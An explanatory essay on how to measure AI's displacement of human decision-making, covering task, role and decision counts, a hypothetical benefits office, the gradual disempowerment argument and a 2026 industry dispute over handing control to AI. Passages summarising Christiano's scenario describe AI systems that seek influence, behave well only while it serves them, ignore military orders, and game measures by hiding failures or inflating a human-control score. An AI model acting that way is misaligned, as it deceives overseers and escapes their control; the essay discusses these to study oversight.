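# Tasks, roles or capability jumps: how to measure AI's displacement of human decision-making

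## What can be counted: tasks, roles, decisions and capabilities

The displacement of human decision-making by artificial intelligence (AI) is the transfer of tasks, jobs and choices from people to machines. It can happen one task at a time, through the abolition of whole jobs, or through a sudden improvement in AI that lets it do a wide range of new work within months. Economists studied lost tasks and lost jobs long before today's AI existed, because looms, telephone switches and office computers also took over human work. AI safety researchers also worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures through many small replacements, without a takeover that anyone could date.

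If AI were taking over the running of society, we could try to measure it by counting tasks, roles, decisions or capabilities. These counts can lead to quite different conclusions about the same office on the same day.

A task is a piece of work that can be described and assigned separately, such as checking an applicant's income. A role is a position that a person holds, made up of many tasks and usually carrying responsibility for a result. Official statistics group similar roles into occupations. A decision is a choice that settles an outcome for someone, such as granting a loan or refusing a claim. Displacement is the transfer of tasks, roles or decisions from people to machines. A capability, by contrast, is something an AI model can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses the model for that purpose.

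### Where the task count comes from

The habit of treating a job as a bundle of tasks comes mostly from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the American economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They wanted to know why employers who bought computers also wanted more college graduates, so they asked which operations a machine could perform instead of looking at job titles. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, and "non-routine" if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write it down. Computers replace people in routine tasks and, by making those tasks cheaper, raise the value of the non-routine work around them.

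In this research, "routine" describes work that a machine can do, not all repetitive work. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, recalls helping to write a survey question on how much of the working day went on short, repetitive tasks. Food service workers, cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks did, and transport workers reported more, although machines of the time could do far less of their work. The boundary between routine and non-routine work has also moved. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque both counted as non-routine. Machines that learn from examples have since taken on both, so the old boundary is of little use for judging current AI, but researchers still use the task as the unit of measurement.

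To test the theory, the three economists used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* as a record of what people did at work. US Labor Department examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations for it on 44 scales. The economists matched those ratings to employment data for 1960 to 1998, which let them separate shifts in employment between occupations from changes in tasks within occupations. They measured the changes within occupations by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions.

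Autor and colleagues use secretaries to show how the tasks within an occupation can change. In 1976 the Labor Department's careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as also training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on duties that managers once handled. A count of secretaries would not show these changes. Autor and colleagues estimated that such changes within occupations made up almost 40% of computers' contribution to the rising demand for educated workers in the last two decades of their data (the abstract gives "almost half"). They called the calculation illustrative, but even a much smaller figure would be a serious problem for anyone who tracks only occupations.

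The Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, replaced the dictionary in 1998. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance and averages at least 3 for importance; the rest are "supplemental". Most recent research on AI and jobs starts from this list, including research that scores occupations for exposure. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the share it does.

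Autor warned that a fixed description of each occupation will systematically understate how much work is changing hands unless someone keeps updating it. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* page, the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations with this type of data. The ratings for most occupations therefore date from earlier releases, and AI systems have changed a good deal between releases.

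The share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with can also differ widely from the share of working time those tasks take. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) use a common scoring method on which language models could help massage therapists with 44% of their tasks, such as keeping treatment records and writing referrals, but those tasks fill only about 16% of their working time. For actuaries, the figures are 37% of tasks and 89% of time. The researchers estimated these time shares by having a language model rank tasks by how long one instance takes, combining the ranking with O\*NET's data on how often workers do each task, and solving for durations that add up to a seven-hour day. In a check with workers from five occupations, the resulting rankings matched the workers' joint ranking about as well as a typical individual's did.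 This is decent support for the order of the tasks, but weaker support for the exact percentages.

### Posts on a payroll

Roles are much easier to count, since employers know whom they pay. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by occupation and projects it ten years ahead. Jobs for the officials who decide whether people qualify for welfare, unemployment benefits or public housing look safe on two projections. O\*NET's *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* page gives 166,800 employees in 2024 and projected growth of 1% to 2% by 2034. Arizona State University's careers page of the same name gives 161,100 jobs and projected growth of 4.4% from 2025 to 2035.

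Neither projection shows whether people or software will decide the claims. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for these officials. One is to "compute and authorize" amounts of assistance, and another is to start the procedures that grant, change, deny or end it. Nearly all the others are interviewing, record-keeping, checking and explaining. If software took over only the task of authorising amounts, it would decide how much a family receives, but a simple task count would change by one seventeenth, about 6%, and the job count would not change.

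A task count can also make a role look safer than it is. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that task-based forecasts implicitly assume the occupation will survive with whatever work is left. That assumption suits a tool that does one thing and hands control back, but it suits an agent badly, because an agent carries out a whole sequence of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Their example is bookkeeping. If agents close the monthly accounts at 80% of human quality, and one person can catch the remaining errors of fifty agents, an employer has little reason to redeploy bookkeepers to the leftover fifth of the work. It is cheaper to abolish the post and keep a few people for exceptions. This is a thought experiment with no payroll data behind it, but the reasoning holds wherever the person stayed employed because the tasks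 needed coordinating.

### Decisions, and what AI could do

Few institutions count decisions. The European Union does so for online platforms, which must file a statement of reasons in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* when they remove or restrict a user's content. The database, named after the Digital Services Act, held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the six months to early September 2026. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

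Platforms themselves report which decisions are automated, and their reports can be incomplete. An audit with nearly the same name, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), compared social media companies' early filings in the database with their separate transparency reports. Two platforms described heavy use of automation in those reports, including full automation of both detection and decision, yet marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews research on the database and finds that platforms comply formally but leave out many optional details. The 43% therefore reflects what companies chose to report, and the true share could be well above it.

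In Germany, members of the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg asked about a remark they attributed to the finance minister, that AI systems already handled 18% of income tax returns. The ministry's reply, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), confirmed the percentage but denied that AI was handling the returns. No official had handled 18% of returns in 2025 because a risk-management system had found no reason to involve one. A monitor that looked only for AI would have missed all of these cases. The change would also have been hard to spot from staff numbers, because automation need not lead to dismissals where posts are already hard to fill. In *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), a written question to Berlin's finance department, state parliament member Sebastian Schlüsselburg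 described the 2016 law behind fully automated processing as a way to offset a growing shortage of staff.

Outside such systems, most decisions are not counted, and almost no private ones are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and that users then appeared to follow these scripts word for word. Measures based on roles or occupational tasks miss these cases because no role disappears and no occupation lists the task.

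AI developers and outside evaluators measure capabilities by testing models before and after release. Some developers set capability thresholds in advance and commit to act when a model reaches them. A related measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike the other counts, these measures can give early warning. But a capability is used only when someone finds it worth paying for. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese factories but sparingly in India, where labour was cheap, although the robots were probably just as capable in both countries.

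### A benefits office with 100 officers

These counts can be compared in a hypothetical benefits office with 100 officers. Each officer has ten tasks and spends 42 minutes of a seven-hour day on each. The office settles 1,000 claims a day, ten per officer. It then gives eight of the tasks to an AI system, including reading applications, checking income and recommending whether to pay. Officers keep the other two, approving claims and answering claimants' questions.

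Displacement is 80% measured by tasks but zero measured by roles, since all 100 officers still have their posts. Both figures are correct but fragile. The 80% matches the share of hours only because the tasks are equally long. If the two remaining tasks had always filled half the day, AI would have taken over 80% of the tasks but only 50% of the hours. The role figure stays at zero only while the budget covers all 100 posts. The remaining work is enough for 20 full-time officers, so the office could dismiss the other 80 next spring, and displacement by roles would rise to 80% without any change in what the AI does.

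| | Before AI | AI does eight tasks, 100 officers stay | AI does eight tasks, 20 officers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks displaced | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Posts lost | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Claims with an officer's approval | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time available per approval | 4 minutes | up to 38 minutes | 4 minutes |

On paper, people make every decision, since an officer approves each of the 1,000 claims. But the officers change the AI's recommendation in only two, so people make either 1,000 decisions a day or two, depending on whether approving a recommendation unchanged counts as a decision.

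Two changes alone don't show how well the officers review the claims. Suppose both changes were corrections. If the AI errs in two claims out of 1,000, the officers have caught every error, and the low figure reflects a good system under careful review. If it errs in 50, the officers sign off on 48 wrong outcomes every day.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper is about superiors and subordinates inside organisations, but the distinction also applies to the officers and the AI in the example. Real authority depends on who has the information, and an overloaded or hurried superior tends to lose real authority to the subordinate who knows the case. The officers used to know the file because they had checked the income themselves. Now the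 AI checks it. With 38 minutes per claim, an officer could rebuild that knowledge and disagree on good grounds. Four minutes was enough when the officer had already done the other work on the file, but it is probably not enough now.

The office could test whether officers were still making the decisions by adding 20 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to the day's pile and stopping those claims before any payment went out. If officers caught 18, their approvals would reflect real decisions. If they caught only one, the figure of 1,000 would just be the number of claims they had signed.

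### Three questions that get run together

How much work AI does, how many people lose their posts and who can still change the outcome are separate questions, though public argument about AI and jobs tends to assume that a high answer to the first implies the rest. In the benefits office, AI does 80% of the work and nobody has lost a post, but staff may or may not still control the claims. The office could also shrink to 20 people and keep control if it gave them fewer claims or better evidence.

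The third question is about oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it. Besides the person who signs off on a decision, a claimant may be able to appeal it, a manager to switch the system off, or a legislature to rewrite the rules. Data from European platforms give a rough measure of appeals. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reported in February 2026 that nearly 50 million moderation decisions had been overturned under the Digital Services Act in two years. That number is small compared with the billions of decisions made, and it leaves out users who never complained. Still, a fully automated decision that a user can get reversed may leave people with more control than one a human approved without thinking about it.

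The same questions apply to any case of automation, from a telephone exchange to a credit score. What would separate counts of tasks, roles and decisions have shown at the time? Who noticed the change (the workers, the people on the receiving end, a regulator or a court), and how long did that take? If gradual changes went unnoticed for longer than abrupt ones, or came to light only after the damage, that would be evidence that gradual displacement tends to escape oversight.

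## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest argument that gradual displacement could escape oversight. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improves only in small steps, as long as companies, governments and ordinary users keep choosing it over people wherever it works better or costs less. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI instead described a powerful system that seizes control quickly.

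### Why institutions have needed people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose one product over another. People also steer them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

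The argument's example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer earns money by working too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century.

States depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that needs a motivated army and an educated workforce has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders. Culture was also constrained by its dependence on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

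Unlike earlier machines, AI could remove this dependence. Looms and washing machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to work the machines could not do. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. If AI can also work out what to calculate, people have much less work left to move to.

Competition then makes it harder to hold back from using AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a government that insists on human analysts and officers may fall behind other states. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which makes people an even weaker alternative. And where markets or politics already reward something harmful, such as addictive content, AI may be better than people at supplying it.

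Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links that might let voters rescue a failing economy, or public opinion restrain a failing state, carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies spent decades using their economic power to win favourable policy and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, with more money to spend and fewer workers able to object by walking out.

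In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy but direct less and less of what the economy and the state do. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford even necessities.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxation shows how these steps fit together. Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year in taxes, with 80 billion from wages and wage-earners' spending and 20 billion from company profits. A general strike that halved the taxes from wages and spending for a year would cost the government 40% of its revenue, a threat few governments could ignore.

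Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Wages have fallen and profits have risen sharply. Of the 150 billion the government now collects, 30 billion comes from the wage side and 120 billion from the profits of a few dozen companies that run AI. The same strike would cost the government 10% of its budget, while the companies could threaten 80% of the budget by moving abroad. The government also has one less reason to pay for good schools, since its income no longer depends on an educated workforce. The constitution hasn't changed, and elections still take place on schedule.

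The public might not mind at first, because the government is 50% richer and can afford generous payments to people who have lost their wages. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it for their income, so the state would gain leverage over them just as they lost theirs over the state. People would then need the government, rather than the economy, to serve their interests, and they would have fewer ways to influence it.

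The nearest real examples are "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens take less part in politics. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, so strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives. But every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and a state with capable enough AI might not. It could depend less on its people than any oil producer has, and there is no historical precedent for what would happen then.

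### Two earlier accounts of slow failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline, but he began from the fact that machine learning is good at reaching goals that can be measured over short periods. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. As AI takes on more of society's work, police forces might cut complaints by hiding their failures. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was having an effect. People would notice some of these problems and fix the measures for a while, until fixing them became too complicated for human reasoning.

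Christiano thought "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense trouble, but they really would be getting richer, and informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. The decline could still end abruptly. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems have come to seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then gives them a reason to stop behaving well. Military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would still have formal authority but would have lost real authority some time earlier.

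Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeed, because every system could follow its instructions faithfully while the companies and agencies giving the instructions gradually stopped serving the public's interests.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, a single overwhelming event, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have wrecked public debate, and criminals can break into most household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and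 regional conflicts grow into wars, because governments no longer have the trust or the capacity to respond together.

That ending would be obvious, but the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear might look like prosperity. A regulator watching for damage could record each of the harms Kasirzadeh describes, but might find very little to record in a country where incomes kept rising while voters gradually lost influence.

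### What a monitor would have to measure

The argument is about influence, which none of the usual counts measures directly. In the hypothetical state funded by AI profits, a task count would show AI doing most of the work and a role count would show the lost jobs, but neither would show that a general strike had lost three-quarters of its force. A count of government decisions would show no change, since ministers would still sign the laws. Influence and these counts can also change independently. People could automate most tasks and keep control through ownership and law, or everyone could stay employed in jobs that no longer affected anything.

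Ordinary economic indicators could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. While wages were still rising, anyone who watched only pay would feel reassured, but a count of automated tasks would show that the need for people was disappearing. Tasks are therefore worth counting, even though the count is weak evidence of who is in control.

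Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces. They would also assess how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence policy, and look for early signs that losses of human influence in one system are spreading to another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying.

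Most of these measures are still counts of what AI does. As in the benefits office, the fraction of corporate decisions made by AI depends on whether approving a recommendation unchanged counts as a decision. Legislation was already hard to read before anyone used AI to draft it. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is much closer to what the argument is about, but Kulveit and colleagues give no formula for it. One could measure how often a government changes course after losing a vote or a court case, and whether that happens less as AI takes over more of its work. RAND, an American research organisation, has tried a more formal approach by modelling who can decide an outcome.

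Kasirzadeh is more concerned with who does the measuring. Specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophic risk tend to work apart, so damage that builds up across several sectors can go unmonitored. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI. Christiano's worry applies to any of these measures. If an agency's reputation depended on a high score for human control, the AI systems helping that agency might become very good at raising the score, whether or not human control had increased.

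### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people hardly fight back in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and that feedback in both accounts only ever makes things worse. Yet people have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

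Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. He also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, Europe and China, because their institutions differ. Fear of a coming breakthrough could change the course of AI development before it arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

American opposition to data centres fits this picture. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). A Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier that year found that 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs (cited in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to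 AI*).

The votes are good evidence that people resist the effects of AI they can easily see, such as new buildings and power bills. They are weak evidence that people would notice machines taking over decisions, because a loss of influence is harder to see. Resistance can still slow that process when people have other motives, such as when a town turns away a data centre to keep its electricity cheap.

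Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop the process, because AI could give states new power over culture and behaviour and make it harder for citizens to organise. They still suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and faster and more representative democratic processes. But they expect restrictions on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since the more companies and states lose from a restriction, the more reason they have to get round it. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

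Christiano, too, predicted popular movements for reform. He even predicted that some states would "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and describes a threshold past which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. So Jedlička overstates when he writes that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. He is right that the scenarios include long explanations of why resistance would fail but little about when it might succeed.

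His own examples don't settle that either. The textile workers noticed the change immediately because they were losing their living, but Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also accepts that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest broke out. Much therefore depends on timing. Resistance has far better prospects if it forms while a strike can still cost the government 40% of its budget than if it forms when a strike can cost it only 10%.

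### If people stay in control of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute an earlier step in the argument, that AI will remove the need for people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that progress in AI methods, the development of applications and their adoption happen at different speeds. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and describe a future in which people and organisations mainly keep control while a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

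In slides for a talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarised the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media also had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

Slow adoption would give voters, courts and regulators more time, but it does not answer an argument about slow change. AI models have progressed rapidly since Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, but this does not refute them, because they were writing about how long institutions take to adopt what models can do. Their expectation about control is the more serious challenge to the argument. If jobs turn into directing and checking AI, companies and governments will still need people, and that dependence will continue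 to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this kind of checking can last, because AI may work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to oversee it closely. Researchers could test this disagreement one workplace at a time by planting errors like those in the benefits office. If the people employed to control the AI stopped catching the errors, the workplace would no longer depend on their judgement, even though they still had jobs.

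Most of the other premises are also empirical, though some are much easier to check than others. Historians can compare how governments behaved when they depended on taxes and when they depended on oil revenue. Researchers can study competitive pressure sector by sector, and it probably varies a great deal. A trading firm that reacts slowly loses money the same day, but Baden-Württemberg's tax office has no competitors that could take its taxpayers. The claim that losses in one system will spread faster than people can correct them is harder to test because it concerns whole societies, and there are few comparable cases. Nobody could confirm that the loss of influence was permanent until it was too late to act.

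One premise is a value judgement. Kulveit and colleagues believe that a rich humanity with little say over its future would have suffered an enormous loss. Someone could accept all their predictions and still think a comfortable life under well-behaved machines was a fair exchange for the lost influence.

### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry were arguing over that exchange by late 2026. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged the audience to reject this consensus and said that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think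 it is good. The text of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), includes a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes similar resignation in an employee of a large AI lab, who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

On 25 November the news site Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He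 had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had been arguing the opposite in public. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

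Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is desirable in many cases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reported that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

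Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks, although by Castro's account he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Commentators disagreed about the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cited Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the denial was consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable. He added that none of the companies had a good alternative to a handover, other than not building superintelligent AI.

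Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for a single car journey but harder to maintain across a whole government. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, officials would let AI complete one task after another, such as drafting a bill or assessing a claim, and would keep signing the results, without anyone ever deciding to let AI govern. Wang, Altman and Amodei all say they oppose handing over society, but they work for companies whose products take over more tasks every year, so their intentions are weak evidence of how much control people are keeping. Mowshowitz also mentions a more practical proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which wants governments to receive reports on how much of their own development work AI companies have already automated.

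## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks: the economics of automated tasks

Apollo Research proposes that AI companies report how much of their work they have automated. Governments would still have to work out how that automation affected the people who used to do the work. Economists have studied the same problem with older technology, and one of their clearest examples involves accounting clerks and inventory clerks. In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept inventories and computed prices. Much of this work followed fixed rules, and over the next four decades computers took over a large part of it in both jobs.

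In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared what happened to accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. The wage figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their typical wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
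| Their typical wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980 inventory clerks were paid more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than inventory clerks. Combining the two jobs into a single category of clerks would show employment growing by a fifth but hide the changes in each job.

### Which tasks the computers took

Most economic models would have predicted similar outcomes for accounting clerks and inventory clerks, because those models are based on how much of a job machines can do. Autor and Thompson look instead at the tasks that remain for people. A job usually combines expert tasks, which need training or know-how that few people have, with inexpert tasks that almost anyone can do.

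For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed simple work such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and those who could do it earned more. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people were qualified for that job, and competition among them pushed wages down.

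Whether a task counts as expert work depends on who does it. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so the same software can free up the professor's time and make the assistant's training worthless. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay by Autor and Thompson, applies this to AI coding tools. Senior engineers hand over routine debugging and spend more time on design, so their wages will probably rise. Junior engineers lose the basic programming that was their main contribution. Autor and Thompson predict lower starting pay for them but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills.

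The same share of automated tasks can therefore have opposite effects on a role. In the hypothetical benefits office, the officers still had to approve claims. If approval requires reconstructing the case and spotting mistakes, the office will want a few well-paid experts, but if it only requires pressing a button, the office can hire almost anyone and pay less. Task displacement is 80% in both cases, but only the experts could disagree with the AI on good grounds.

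In the mathematical version of the argument, wages in a single occupation can rise and then collapse, much as they did for the whole economy in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted. Machines in the model take over easier tasks first, then harder ones. Suppose an occupation's hardest task sits at 0.6 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. As machines advance from 0.1 to 0.5, people in the occupation become more productive and their wages rise, because the task at 0.6 still keeps other workers out. When machines reach 0.6, that barrier disappears. Wages drop at once to the level of unskilled work, and employment jumps as new people enter. Real occupations are too varied for wages and employment to change this abruptly.

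This prediction assumes that each worker must do all the tasks in the job that machines can't. Autor and Thompson don't model why those tasks stay in one job, though they give the example of professionals who file their own travel expense claims because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. The prediction fails where an employer can split up the job. A company might give the accounting clerk's hard problems to a qualified accountant and abolish the clerk's post, so the clerk wouldn't benefit when the remaining work became more valuable. Gupta and Kumar expect AI agents to make that kind of reorganisation more common.

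### Testing the idea on 303 occupations

The two occupations could have diverged for many reasons besides automation. The growth of online shopping must have created work for inventory clerks regardless of automation, although higher demand alone should have raised their wages. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined in number because employers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

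To test the idea more widely, they matched task descriptions from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O\*NET for 2018. They used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to judge which tasks had disappeared, survived under new wording or been added. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with one in six of the new ones.

They measured expertise by the vocabulary of the task descriptions. A word counts as expert if it is rare and tends to appear in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it appears mostly in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, including law, medicine and philosophy. A task's score is the average for its words, with corrections for words such as "mop", which is uncommon in print but familiar to most ten-year-olds.

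Across the 303 occupations, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with an 18% rise in wages. A rise in expertise one-tenth as large went with a fall of about 5% in employment. After allowing for changes in expertise, a 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 14% more employment.

These patterns are unlikely to be chance, but changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that other factors left unexplained, so they would be a poor guide to the future of any single occupation. The evidence on employment is weaker than the evidence on wages. In the test that came closest to isolating the effect of automation, the link with employment appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They dropped them because the model assumes every job keeps some work that machines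 cannot do. This is a fair way to test the model, but it excludes the jobs that someone worried about displacement would most want to understand.

The vocabulary measure also fails for managers. Among executive occupations, higher expertise scores went with lower pay, probably because official descriptions of executive work use vague phrases such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". Decisions can usually be described without technical words, so a measure built from task descriptions is least reliable for people who mostly make decisions.

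Nobody counted the clerks' decisions either. A task count would have shown both occupations losing work to computers. A count of roles would have shown that the number of accounting clerks fell while the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, but not that inventory clerks were losing the part of their job that called for judgement as software took over pricing calculations and stock tracking.

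Some workers noticed the change in their work long before economists explained it. In 2013, an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse said, "We are machines, we are robots," a remark that Autor and Thompson quote. Official statistics had shown the divergence in wages and employment all along, but the explanation depended on comparing task lists from 1977 and 2018, and it appeared in 2025. Warehouse work may since have started to change direction. Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid posts.

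### Labour's share of the economy

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of how automation affects workers across a whole economy. In *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), they arrange all tasks along a line from the oldest, at N−1, to the newest, at N. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, each task receives an equal share of spending, and the money spent on human tasks goes to workers. Labour's share of national income is then the length of the human part of the line:

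labour's share = N − I

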